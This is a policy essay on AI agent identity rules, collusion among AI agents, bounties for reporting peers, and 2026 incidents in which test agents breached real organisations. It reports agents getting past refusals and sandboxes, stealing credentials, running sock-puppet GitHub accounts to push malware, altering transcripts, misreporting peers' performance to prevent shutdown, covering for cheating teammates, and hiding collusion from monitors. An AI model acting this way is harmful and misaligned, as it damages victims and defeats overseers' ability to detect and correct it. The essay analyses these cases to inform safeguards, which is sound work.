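Cramton and Schwartz, whose project began with advice to the US Department of Justice, studied an FCC spectrum auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997. Only a small fraction of the bidders commonly sent such signals, and prices were hardly different in the markets where they did. Yet these bidders won more than 40 percent of the spectrum and paid significantly less for it overall. The difference was 36 percent per inhabitant on two of the three groups of licences, according to slides on the study, *Collusive Bidding Lessons from the FCC Spectrum Auctions*.

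Reputation may explain the discount. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, counts 37 retaliatory bids among the nearly 19,000 in the study, and argues that a few are enough to make rivals avoid a bidder in every market. A bidder can build this kind of reputation only if rivals can see its name. But the figures don't prove that signalling caused the discount, because companies that signalled may also have picked licences that fewer rivals wanted.

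The FCC later made signalling harder by introducing "click box" bidding, in which bidders chose from nine fixed increases and could no longer write a message in the last digits of a bid. It also moved to anonymous bidding, in which bidders couldn't see who had made a rival bid, and used it in its large 2008 auction. Anonymity addresses a problem that click boxes don't, since a company that knows where its rival is winning can retaliate without a code. Because the FCC changed more than one rule, its later auctions can't show how much anonymity achieved by itself.

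Anonymity also makes cartels less stable. Cartels often have the winner of an auction pay the members who held back. If the auctioneer doesn't reveal who registered and who won, a member can win under another company's name and avoid paying the others.

All of these bidders were known companies that the government could fine or sue. They were identified about as well as AI agents could be under any scheme, and some of them still signalled to their rivals publicly. AI agents could do the same across thousands of small auctions a day, where no human reads the last digits of a bid.

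### What identity records can't show

A complete set of identity records could show that two agents were in contact before their prices rose, but usually not whether the contact was collusion. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) would ideally count behavior as collusion only if the agents would have acted differently without communicating. Checking that means rerunning events with a message removed, which an investigator often can't do. The paper instead uses a weaker test, in which agents communicate and then take harmful actions. Two suppliers that discussed a delivery and later raised prices for unrelated reasons might meet this test without having colluded.

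Reading agents' messages may not reveal collusion. Rose and colleagues examined other researchers' simulations in which agents had begun to collude without being told to. In one simulation, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, found that a monitor could miss collusion or report it falsely, depending on how many sellers' messages it read. He simulated 50 markets, each with three sellers and three buyers. In some, two sellers used a secret code or shared a bonus, and in ten nobody colluded. A monitor that read one seller's messages reported no collusion in any of the 50 markets. A monitor that read every seller's messages flagged nine of the ten markets where nobody colluded.

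A better method tests how the recipient reacts to a message. Denamganaï replayed the situation in which a seller had received a message, but reworded it without changing its meaning. He then put a fresh copy of the same model, which didn't know the code, in the seller's place. If only the original seller reacts to the new wording, the old wording probably contained a code. On a scale where 0 means that both react equally, the gap was 0.59 when the sellers used only a code, and close to 0 in markets without one. The method can't detect codes that depend on what a message means, or sellers who send innocent messages but keep prices high because they share a bonus.

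Rose and colleagues instead read the models' internal activity. For each of four open models, their best detector almost perfectly separated honest from colluding groups in a card game with hidden signals. It worked less well on collusion that arose without instructions, which is the kind an investigator would most want to find.

Both methods need data that the agents' operators hold. Identity records don't reveal collusion, but an investigator can use them to find out which companies to ask for logs and models. If an agent runs on an unknown computer, the investigator has nobody to ask. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that some pricing programs learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, so in those cases there may be no message or meeting to find.

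### Who should see an identity

Visible identities can hinder or help collusion, depending on who sees them. Somebody has to be able to compare the bidders' principals to discover that one owner is behind twenty of them, but the other bidders don't need that information. A colluder does need to recognise its peers to find a partner or punish one that cheats.

| Who sees the identity | One owner posing as twenty bidders | Colluders who don't know each other |
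|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Anyone can notice | They can choose partners by model, owner or record, and punish cheats |
| Only the counterparty | The auctioneer can notice | They can't recognise rival bidders, but a buyer and a seller can recognise each other |
| Only a registry | The registry has to check and warn the auctioneer | They have to find each other by hinting or make contact elsewhere |

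For the cleaning contract, the best arrangement is probably for the registry to know the owners and give the city a pseudonym for each bidder that changes with every auction. The city could enforce one bid per owner, the bidders would see only prices, and an investigator could ask the registry for names if something looked wrong. If pseudonyms lasted for years, cartel members could build up track records with one another even if nobody knew their names. The Chinese registration system that hides owners from shops has this weakness, since each agent keeps the same public address everywhere. The public register of owners that Arbel and colleagues want for their AI-run corporations would go further by letting a colluder look up a peer's owner.

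Showing an identity only to the counterparty suits most ordinary purchases, but an agent can also collude with its counterparty. Dana Reyes's agent might overpay a seller's agent in return for something Reyes never sees. A label showing that both agents run on the same model could make that more likely. The seller could learn that a bank has verified Reyes without learning which model she uses, but then it couldn't take extra care with a version that has known security holes.

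Hiding identities has drawbacks for honest parties too. According to the slides on the spectrum study, a bidder may have good reasons to care which markets a competitor wins, and an auction loses transparency when it hides the names. Honest bidders may also be the first to notice that the same two companies take turns winning, and Brin's proposal relies on this sort of vigilance. If names were hidden, an agent could still report a pseudonym to the registry, but it would find it harder to spot a pattern across many auctions.

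Hiding the labels also doesn't stop agents from revealing them. Two agents that want to find each other can exchange credentials in private, unless only the registry or the auctioneer can verify them. Colluders whose owners already know each other can agree before the auction.

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend that agents see only what they need to know about each other's abilities, while the software that coordinates them records which model each one runs on. A company can do this with its own agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents within one company from those in shared marketplaces, where several organisations agree on rules, and those on the open internet, which has no central authority. A marketplace could require agents to hide their identities from each other as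 a condition of entry. On the open internet, each operator decides who sees its agent's identity, and an operator that wants to collude will show it to likely partners.

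## Whether AI systems would report one another

Records often can't show whether two agents colluded, but the agents know, and a rival that deals with them every day may suspect it. Brin's proposal depends on such agents reporting collusion in return for computing resources.

### How a bounty would work

In his WIRED essay *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, Brin especially wants AIs to denounce others that refuse to show proper ID. He thinks the competing AIs should be about equally strong, presumably because a weak AI couldn't keep track of what a much stronger one was doing. He doesn't want to define misconduct in advance or say how a court for AIs would work, so an AI would have to guess which reports humans will later reward.

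*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) has a more detailed version. Suppose an agent bidding in the city's cleaning auctions notices that two rivals take turns winning, which would be unlikely if they were competing. It reports the pattern to an overseer, either a person or a program. If the overseer confirms the report, the agent receives money from a bounty pool. The paper also suggests whistleblower agents that don't bid and earn rewards only for detecting collusion. Such an agent has no share of a cartel's profits to protect, but it sees less of what the cartel does than a member would.

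Both the AI that reports and the AI it accuses need lasting identities. A reporter that shuts down after one task can't use a reward next month, and an overseer can't check whether a reporter's earlier accusations were true if it doesn't recognise the reporter. If the accused has no lasting identity, revoking its credential achieves little.

Colluders may try to stop their partners from reporting them. The 2026 paper *Breaking the Secret* considers teams of colluding robots in which each member must post a deposit and forfeits it by reporting the group. The paper proposes hiding the reporter's identity from the other colluders. Suppose a member earns $50 from a cartel, would get $80 for reporting it, and would lose a $60 deposit if its partners found out. Reporting then earns the member more than staying silent only if its partners don't find out. They might never learn who reported a cartel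 of ten, but in a cartel of two the partner can usually guess.

The paper concludes that a suitable reward makes reporting the better choice for every rational agent, and that collusion therefore can't last. This holds only for agents that want what the reward can buy. Among those agents, the reward also raises L, the loss a colluder risks by approaching the wrong peer.

### Drexler's argument that collusion is fragile

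Brin (2025) complained in *AI and consciousness* that nobody in AI was talking about using rivalry between AIs in this way. But the engineer Eric Drexler had made a related argument in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* and returned to it in a 2022 essay, "Applying superintelligence without collusion".

Drexler was answering the worry that highly capable AIs would all cooperate against humans. He argues that collusion among many differing systems is fragile because any one of them can expose it. A developer could ask one system for a plan and reward several others for finding flaws in it. A harmful plan would then be approved only if every capable critic kept quiet.

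The argument that AI systems would report one another is strongest when there are many systems with different training, knowledge and goals, and when they can't communicate freely. It also helps if they meet only once, so that none can reward another's silence later. Brin's plan conflicts with this last condition, because an agent that keeps its identity long enough to collect a bounty can also return a favour or punish a betrayal. A developer can ensure that its own systems meet only once, but nobody can impose that on agents that trade across the open internet.

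Copies of the same model may not behave as rivals. Suppose each colluder has a 90 percent chance of keeping quiet. If twenty colluders choose independently, the chance that all of them keep the secret is 12 percent. If all twenty are copies that always choose alike, the chance is 90 percent, the same as for a single colluder. With five copies of each of four models, it is 66 percent. Drexler's argument therefore depends more on how many agents decide independently than on how many there are.

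*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that an AI monitor judged the same action more favourably when the context implied that the monitor itself had taken it. The paper distinguishes this from scheming, in which a monitor might deliberately refuse to report an action by another copy of itself. But this bias could lead even an honest monitor to excuse a copy's misconduct. A marketplace could reduce the risk by having a different company's model judge each report.

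### What cartels teach about confession

Competition authorities already encourage cartel members to report one another through leniency programmes. The first company to confess and cooperate can avoid criminal prosecution in the United States and a fine in the European Union. Later ones usually get a smaller benefit or none.

Leniency programmes for cartels work by making partners distrust each other. Suppose two companies each face a $100 million fine, with a 10 percent chance that the authorities discover their cartel unaided. If both keep quiet, each has an expected loss of $10 million. But a company that expects its partner to confess faces the full $100 million unless it confesses first. So if either company starts to doubt the other, both have a reason to confess quickly.

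The US Justice Department made its leniency programme more generous in 1993, and applications rose from about one a year to about one a month. This doesn't show that cartels became rarer, since nobody can count the ones that stay hidden. Nathan Miller, in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), looked at the timing of discoveries instead. If leniency both exposes old cartels and discourages new ones, discoveries should jump at first and then fall below their earlier level, and they did. His model implied that leniency cut cartel formation by roughly 60 percent and raised the detection rate by about as much. Steffen Brenner's 2009 study of the first European programme found that investigations became faster, but it found no clear sign that cartels had become less stable.

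Maria Bigoni and colleagues compared leniency with bounties in a 2012 laboratory experiment, *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*. Participants playing competing sellers formed fewer cartels when the first to confess escaped the fine, but the cartels that survived kept their prices high. When the experimenters paid participants to report cartels, the participants did so routinely and prices fell. This supports Brin's preference for rewards, at least for humans motivated by money.

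Leniency may work less well on AI agents. Two copies with the same aims have little reason to compete to confess first, and an escaped copy may have no fine to avoid. When an agent colludes on its owner's orders, the owner is fined and decides whether to confess. The agent could report its owner, and *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that artificial agents should be able to do so when the public interest outweighs their duty of secrecy. But many companies, including honest ones, would hesitate to give confidential records to an agent that might share them with an investigator.

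An AI that reports its own misbehaviour may also choose to report to whoever is most lenient. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gave models tools for reporting their own misbehaviour to an AI monitor or to humans of different seniority. When the researchers required or rewarded reporting, the models reported to the stricter humans less often and to the strictest almost never. A leniency programme for AIs should therefore assign the judge rather than let the AI choose one. Developers can also train AIs to confess. The paper cites work in which training agents to report their own scheming reduced undetected scheming more than comparable outside monitors did.

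### What models do when a peer misbehaves

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested whether agents report a cheating teammate without being asked. Teams of three agents were given coding tasks that could not be completed honestly, because one of the tests contradicted the instructions. Half of the teams were told that a human auditor would review the team chat. A fourth teammate, Agent 4, was a script. In a third of the teams, it announced in the chat that it had faked a pass on its own broken test and that everyone did this. The researchers counted how many agents mentioned Agent 4's cheating in their final report to the user.

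| Model | Read Agent 4's message | Cheated in teams where Agent 4 cheated | Reported Agent 4, no auditor | Reported Agent 4, auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.8 percent | 0 percent | 90.0 percent | 96.7 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7 percent | 0 percent | 86.7 percent | 86.7 percent |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.3 percent | 98.3 percent | 0–20 percent | 0–20 percent |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.8 percent | 98.3 percent | 0–20 percent | 0–20 percent |
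| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.0 percent | 90.0 percent | 0–20 percent | 0–20 percent |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5 percent | 76.7 percent | 0–20 percent | 0–20 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 percent | 100 percent | 0–20 percent | 0–20 percent |

The reading figures also include teams in which Agent 4 behaved honestly. GPT-5.6 Sol never read the message, because it submitted its work as soon as the tests passed, so its silence doesn't show whether it would have protected a cheating agent. The other four models that stayed quiet usually knew about the cheating.

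Mentioning an auditor made little difference. Across all models, 31.0 percent of agents reported Agent 4 when an auditor was mentioned and 29.0 percent when one was not, a gap that could be due to chance. The warning concerned the chat and not the final reports, so a more direct warning might have had more effect.

The two models that reported Agent 4 were the only two that never cheated. They may be more honest, or the others may have kept quiet because they had done the same thing. Leniency would help only with agents that kept quiet to protect themselves. Some of the reports may not have been complaints. One DeepSeek agent told the user that it had cheated "following the team's established practice", citing Agent 4.

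These results partly support Drexler. A Claude agent on the team would probably have reported the cheating, while a team made up only of the other models might not have. But colluders who can see which model a peer runs on would leave Claude out.

Agents told to report suspicious behaviour may still not notice it. Kaushik and colleagues hid two schemers in workplace chats where the ordinary agents had instructions to flag suspicious behaviour, and none of them flagged a schemer.

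Asking an agent directly may work better than waiting for it to volunteer information. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), pairs of agents had learned to approve each other's work without checking it. They approved 50 of 60 pieces of work without receiving the log they needed to check them, compared with 5 of 60 for fresh agents. But when an auditor asked, none covered for its partner, and they admitted that the log had never arrived. The test used only one model, GPT-6-Luna, and the researchers describe it as exploratory. It still suggests that an investigator who can't offer a bounty should question the agents.

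### When models protect a peer

Agent 4 suffered no visible harm from being reported. Models may behave differently when a report could get another AI shut down. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models on ordinary tasks, giving them information about their past dealings with another AI. All eight sometimes acted to save that AI from shutdown, for example by misreporting its performance or interfering with the shutdown. They did so even for peers they recognised as uncooperative, though more often for cooperative ones. The highest rate was 99 percent, but the typical rate was lower. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune, in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), that the prompt didn't mention protecting the peer.

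The models included two earlier versions of Claude, so the high reporting rates that Ozer and colleagues found for newer versions may not hold when the stakes are higher. This is a problem for Brin's scheme, because a penalty severe enough to deter misconduct may also make other AIs less willing to report it.

Some models seem to treat a peer differently when it is the same model. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied how much consideration five models showed other AIs in seven simulated settings. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more towards their own model family than towards others. Opus 4.8 was also the most likely of the five to support an AI that expressed distress, but a model can support an AI and still report it for cheating. Ozer and colleagues didn't tell their agents which model Agent 4 ran on, so their results can't show whether agents are more reluctant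 to report a peer that runs on their own model.

Training can also weaken reporting without anyone intending it. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trained agents on rewards earned as a group and tested them in three scenarios that called for human attention. In two of them, reports to humans fell to almost zero, within 100 training steps in one and 150 in the other, and stayed there until step 200. In the third, reporting fell but later recovered. The agents mostly still recognised that something was wrong. One explanation the paper offers is that training never rewarded them for contacting anyone outside the group. If so, a bounty offered after training may have to overcome habits agents have already learned.

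### False reports and staged offences

A bounty also rewards false reports that convince the overseer. Requiring a deposit with each report discourages weak accusations. If a reporter gains R when the overseer upholds its report and loses a deposit D when the overseer rejects it, reporting pays only when the chance of success exceeds D/(R + D). With a $100 reward, that threshold is 20 percent for a $25 deposit and 80 percent for a $400 deposit. The larger deposit would save the overseer work, but it could also prevent an honest newcomer with good evidence from reporting because it can't afford the deposit.

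A deposit won't stop a liar who profits in some other way. If a false report gets a rival suspended on the day the city awards a $100,000 contract, losing a $400 deposit is a small price. The overseer could prevent this by checking the evidence before suspending the accused, except when waiting would be dangerous. It could also revoke the credentials of proven liars, but that would deter an operator only if new credentials were hard to get.

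Colluders can stage offences too. An operator could register a throwaway agent for $5, have it break a rule openly, and collect $100 when a second agent reports it. The overseer can make this unprofitable by paying the bounty out of the offender's own deposit. If the offender forfeits $200 and the reporter gets half, the pair loses $100. But an escaped copy that never registered has posted no deposit, so rewards for exposing unidentified AIs, which Brin especially wants, would need another source of funding. Operators could stage those offences as well.

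Other bargains would leave less evidence. Two rivals that know about each other's misconduct could agree to keep quiet. They could also report each other's minor offences, build records as reliable informants, and later use those records to discredit an honest agent.

Someone has to judge these reports. Brin assumes that humans can't keep up with AIs, but if AIs also judge the accusations, humans have to trust those judges. One compromise is to have two AI judges from different companies decide the cases they agree on and send the rest to a person. Ozer and colleagues did this to decide whether each agent's final report accused Agent 4, and the judges agreed on 95.4 percent of the reports. At that rate, a marketplace with 100,000 reports a day would send about 4,600 to humans. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 96 people working eight-hour days.

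The overseer would need much longer to check whether an accusation is true than to confirm that one was made. It could limit the work by rewarding only reports that come with evidence it can check quickly, such as a forged signature or a payment above an agreed limit. Agents would then have little reason to report a peer's hidden aims, which seldom leave such evidence.

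## Systems that misbehave under a valid identity or a false one

An agent that hides its aims from its peers can also hide them from an identity check, because a credential identifies the agent without revealing its intentions. Suppose a reputable company makes the model behind Dana Reyes's shopping agent, and the model schemes in one deployment out of a thousand. The scheming agent presents the same genuine credentials as the honest ones, so the check doesn't change the shop's one in a thousand chance of dealing with a schemer.

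A scheming AI can have a valid identity, which is probably the most serious objection to Brin's claim that refusal would put scheming AIs at a disadvantage. The systems with the most opportunity to do harm are likely to have the best credentials, since they come from large developers and already have access to many customers' accounts. Refusing unidentified agents would send these systems more business. A system that schemes inside its developer's offices may not need business from anyone, because the developer supplies its chips and electricity.

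Defenders of the rule can answer that identity still restricts such a system. If its credentials lead to one principal, it can't pose as several independent parties, such as a seller and a satisfied customer who recommends the seller. Its actions under its own name leave records, so once somebody catches it misbehaving, the developer can look for the same behaviour elsewhere. A copy that leaves its deployment can't truthfully use the old credentials, so it has to find computing power without them. A scheming system must therefore risk being traced under its own name or be refused for not having one. This answer assumes that the system can't use somebody else's name and that somebody checks the records.

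Four incidents in 2026 provide a rough test. In each, agents run by a well-known organisation broke into outsiders' systems, or tried to, during tests or research. The incidents aren't clear cases of scheming. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) attribute the behaviour to models trying to complete their assigned tasks. The agents also ran without some of the safeguards used in the public versions. But a business has the same identity checks available whatever the intruder's motive.

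### Breaches where nobody asked for an identity

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine reached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal refused some of its requests and the agent found a way around the refusal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. OpenAI also said the agent hadn't needed a private account or password, in an email quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

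The portal did not check the agent's identity. If it had, the agent could have truthfully shown that it worked for OpenAI and was looking for health statistics, which the portal exists to provide. The agent would have got in, and the flaw would still have been there. The portal did refuse the agent, but the refusal failed because the software enforcing it was faulty.

Two of the three breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July were similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, models entered the systems of real organisations after Anthropic told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. In four of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data, and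 carried on after recognising that the company was real. In another run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The models got in through basic weaknesses, such as poor passwords and pages that didn't require a login. Better login checks for every visitor would probably have stopped them. A rule aimed only at AI agents would have added little, because a page with no login wouldn't check an agent's credential either.

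### Genuine credentials in the wrong hands

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July used other people's credentials. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents got out by exploiting a flaw in a shared software service. On 10 July, one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and passed them to other agents. Over the next three days, agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its servers and download four private code repositories.

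About 1,200 agents shared an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, which is closer to scheming than anything in the other three incidents. They also gave themselves names on the board, so agents can evidently create lasting identities among themselves without a registry. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

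Hugging Face checked credentials, and the ones the agents used were genuine. They worked like passwords, so signed requests would have been safer, though people sometimes publish private keys by accident too. No check on customers would have helped in the later stages, when agents took credentials belonging to Hugging Face's own systems. One agent used stolen signing material to forge a token, then used the token to download a private file.

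Refusing unidentified agents probably wouldn't have prevented the attack. The agents used real users' accounts, so a check like a shop's would have had to detect that software was operating them. The agents might also have gained access by identifying themselves truthfully, since OpenAI was already a Hugging Face customer.

OpenAI's own identity controls had failed earlier. Many of its agents shared one credential for the software service. On 5 July, after agents had taken over the service, OpenAI revoked their credentials. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way to exchange messages through the service. Revoking a credential achieves little if the agent can issue itself another one. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found signing material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves administrators again.

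After the attack, OpenAI did something close to cancelling every credential for a model version. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with that family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the main model and its derivatives. It still had to shut down another saved version on 29 July, after finding that this version belonged to the same family. An outside company trying to refuse every model related to a dangerous one would have a harder job and would depend on the developer for a complete list.

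### One agent posing as several people

A limit of one identity per principal would have been most useful in the case reported by the UK's AISI. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models, in which the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

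In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a code change with hidden malware to a real open-source project. It opened several accounts on GitHub, where the project's developers work, and used anonymity tools to get past the site's bot detection, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*. It also emailed the developers under invented names.

When a member of the public warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied this from the account that had proposed it, then used a second account to claim to have reviewed the code. The agent planned to post the second comment a few minutes after the first so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated", according to a summary of the model's reasoning in a diagram from the institute's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026). A human maintainer refused the change.

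The identity check failed, and people prevented the harm by looking at the code. If GitHub had tied every account to a principal, both accounts would have led to AISI, and the maintainer could have ignored the endorsement because it came from the author. But the agent could still have proposed the change, and it might even have received less scrutiny under the name of a British government institute.

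Agents also passed accounts to one another. One left instructions on GitHub for reusing the accounts it had created, and agents in later runs found and used them. A cap on the number of accounts therefore doesn't stop many agents from sharing one.

An identity check delayed the model for longer in the remaining breach that Anthropic disclosed. Mythos 5 was trying to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of software, and needed an account there. The account required an email address, which required a phone number. The model couldn't find a free number, and its attempts to get money for one failed. It then found another email provider that let it register. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model stole that company's credentials and used them to get further into the company's systems.

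Refusal would have had its best chance of preventing harm here. If PyPI had accepted packages only from publishers with a verified principal, Mythos 5 would have had to use the name of Anthropic or its testing partner, or steal someone's account. The rule would also turn away honest volunteers who publish under a pseudonym, unless they could prove they had a principal without revealing who it was. It would be only as strict as the least careful issuer PyPI accepted, just as the phone check was only as strict as the least careful email provider.

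A credential could also have correctly stated this agent's developer, model and operator throughout the run without revealing how its reasoning changed. According to Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 correctly concluded early in the run that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026.

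### How those affected found out

An agent's identity can also help after a breach, by showing the victim whom to contact. No agent credential did this in any of the four incidents:

| Incident | When it happened | When the operator contacted those affected | How the operator discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September | OpenAI reviewed records of old runs |
| Anthropic's three breaches | The earliest in April | 27 July | Anthropic reviewed records of old runs |
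| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | An internal alert led OpenAI to stolen Hugging Face credentials |
| AISI's runs | 25–28 July | Before it published its report in August | A monitor noticed data leaving through an anonymity network |

Identification would have made the most difference at Hugging Face. When the company disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they ran on (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The companies connected the attack to OpenAI on 20 July, when OpenAI found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. Faster identification wouldn't have undone the breach, but if Hugging Face had been able to name OpenAI on 16 July, OpenAI could have stopped the tests before 19 July, when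 agents took over more of OpenAI's systems.

However, someone would have had to make the agents carry an ID during the attack, because an agent that breaks the rules can leave out its credential. Its operator could instead label all traffic leaving the operator's network, so the agent has no choice. But the OpenAI agents got out by a route that avoided the company's network controls, and the AISI agent used Tor, a network designed to hide where traffic comes from.

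Identification wasn't the main cause of the delay in the Medicare case. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August and knew whose portal it was, but didn't tell the agency for another 29 days. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before reporting the breach, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, and the agency first looked at it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Australia is considering a duty to report such incidents, which would have saved more time than an agent ID.

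Kwon also agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had missed it. The two companies that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed their breaches either. A signed request in a log doesn't help a victim who doesn't know to check the log.

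Operators can also have a trail and fail to act on it. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity on its network to the evaluation responsible. They also noticed that the agents were using the software service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

Reviewing the records afterwards is expensive. By October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models help review about 50 petabytes of data, and it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. The records may also be false. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had altered parts of the transcript to show a different command from the one they had run. The changes they saw were all small. The risk of tampering is a reason for each counterparty to keep its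 own copy of an agent's signed requests, since the agent would have to break into a second organisation to change that copy.

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all eventually came forward. A criminal who had used an agent in the same way would not have emailed the Australian government, and Hugging Face might still not know who had attacked it. A trail is therefore more useful against criminals than against a reputable company's agents, but criminals also have more reason to use stolen credentials, which would lead investigators to the wrong person.

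### Whether models can get through identity checks

A system without valid credentials may be able to get some by passing the same checks as an honest customer. In *RepliBench* (2025), AISI tested five models on the skills an AI would need to copy itself and keep running without human help, including obtaining money and computing power. The models could start machines at cloud companies, but they struggled to pass know-your-customer checks. The best-performing model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is now several generations old.

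The July incidents were an accidental test of a newer model, Mythos 5. It opened accounts on GitHub despite the site's bot detection and on PyPI despite having no phone number, but it failed to get a phone number or the money to pay for one. These were ordinary sign-up checks, much weaker than a bank's. The incident reports don't describe any agent passing a passport check or a face scan, opening a bank account, or paying for its own computing power, so they don't show whether models have become better at passing know-your-customer checks since 2025.

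These cases also can't be used to calculate a success rate, because the agents chose their own targets and gave up when another route looked easier. Researchers could test this properly by giving a model a small budget and staged copies of real sign-up systems, from an email form to a bank's video interview. They would then record how many accounts the model opened, what each one cost, and how long each lasted before the provider closed it.

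These numbers would help estimate how much a hidden system loses through refusal. In the earlier example, evading the rule took 5 in resources and added 10 in expected penalties, so the system could never lose more than 15 because of the rule. If opening accounts took no resources, that limit would fall to 10. If each account lasted only a day, the system would have to keep spending resources on new ones, and the limit would rise.

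The OpenAI agents also used Hugging Face's servers and ran code in a workspace that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Because they didn't rent these machines, they didn't have to pass any check on new customers. But sending commands to a hijacked machine takes far less computing power than running a large model on it. OpenAI doesn't describe a copy of its model running on those machines, and Anthropic states that Claude didn't copy itself out in any of its incidents. The models kept running on computing power supplied by the developers and AISI, so none of the incidents tests the hope that an escaped copy would be "unbanked" and left with nowhere to run.

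### What the rule does to each hidden actor

When a system schemes under a valid identity, most of the useful measures are outside the rule, such as narrow permissions and monitoring by people who can stop the system. The other three actors need an identity they aren't entitled to, or many more identities than they should have, and the rule can make those harder to get.

| Hidden actor | How it can get past the rule | What the rule does to it | What would hinder it more |
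|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped copy | Steal a credential, hire a human front, hijack a computer, or find sellers who don't ask | Raises its costs, especially if it wants to rent a lot of computing power | Strict customer checks at cloud companies, and better security on computers it could hijack |
| Criminal's agent | Use a stolen or borrowed credential | Makes the criminal traceable, if the credential names the right person | Credentials that are hard to steal or lend, and spending limits on each account |
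| Operator of many false identities | Collect credentials from a careless issuer, or pay people to register agents | Very little if new identities are cheap | One identity per principal, with issuers that compare records |
| System that schemes with valid credentials | Show its credentials | Nothing until somebody catches it, except that it can't easily pose as several parties; afterwards, tracing and revocation are easier | Tests of its behaviour, narrow permissions, and records it can't alter |

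## What identity checks have achieved with companies, phone calls and online comments

No country has yet tried to shut unidentified AI agents out of its economy, so nobody has measured how much the rule would hinder any of these hidden actors. The closest evidence comes from older rules that require businesses to identify companies, bank customers, callers and phone users.

### Anonymous companies

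An escaped copy has no legal identity, but it could act through a shell company, a legal entity with little or no business of its own. A shell company can own property and hold a bank account, and it costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, expects authorities to be able to find out who really controls such a company. In practice, this mostly depends on whether corporate service providers, the firms that set up companies for clients, ask for proof of identity.

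In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether these firms ask customers for identification. They posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and which identity documents they would have to send. About six in ten emails got no answer. In 22 percent of the replies, the provider asked for no identification, and in another 26 percent it asked for something weaker than a certified copy of a passport or similar document. The rest were split about evenly between demands for a certified copy and refusals to do business.

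The researchers varied the emails at random to see what made providers more careful. The basic email came from a resident of a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. Other versions added a warning sign, mentioned the rules or offered extra money:

| Email | Provider offered a company without ID | Provider demanded certified ID | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.7 percent | 18.9 percent | 44.9 percent |
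| Sender comes from a corrupt country and works in government procurement | 8.9 percent | 15.2 percent | 53.6 percent |
| Sender shows signs of financing terrorism | 5.4 percent | 15.3 percent | 58.1 percent |
| Mentions the international rule | 9.0 percent | 16.9 percent | 48.6 percent |
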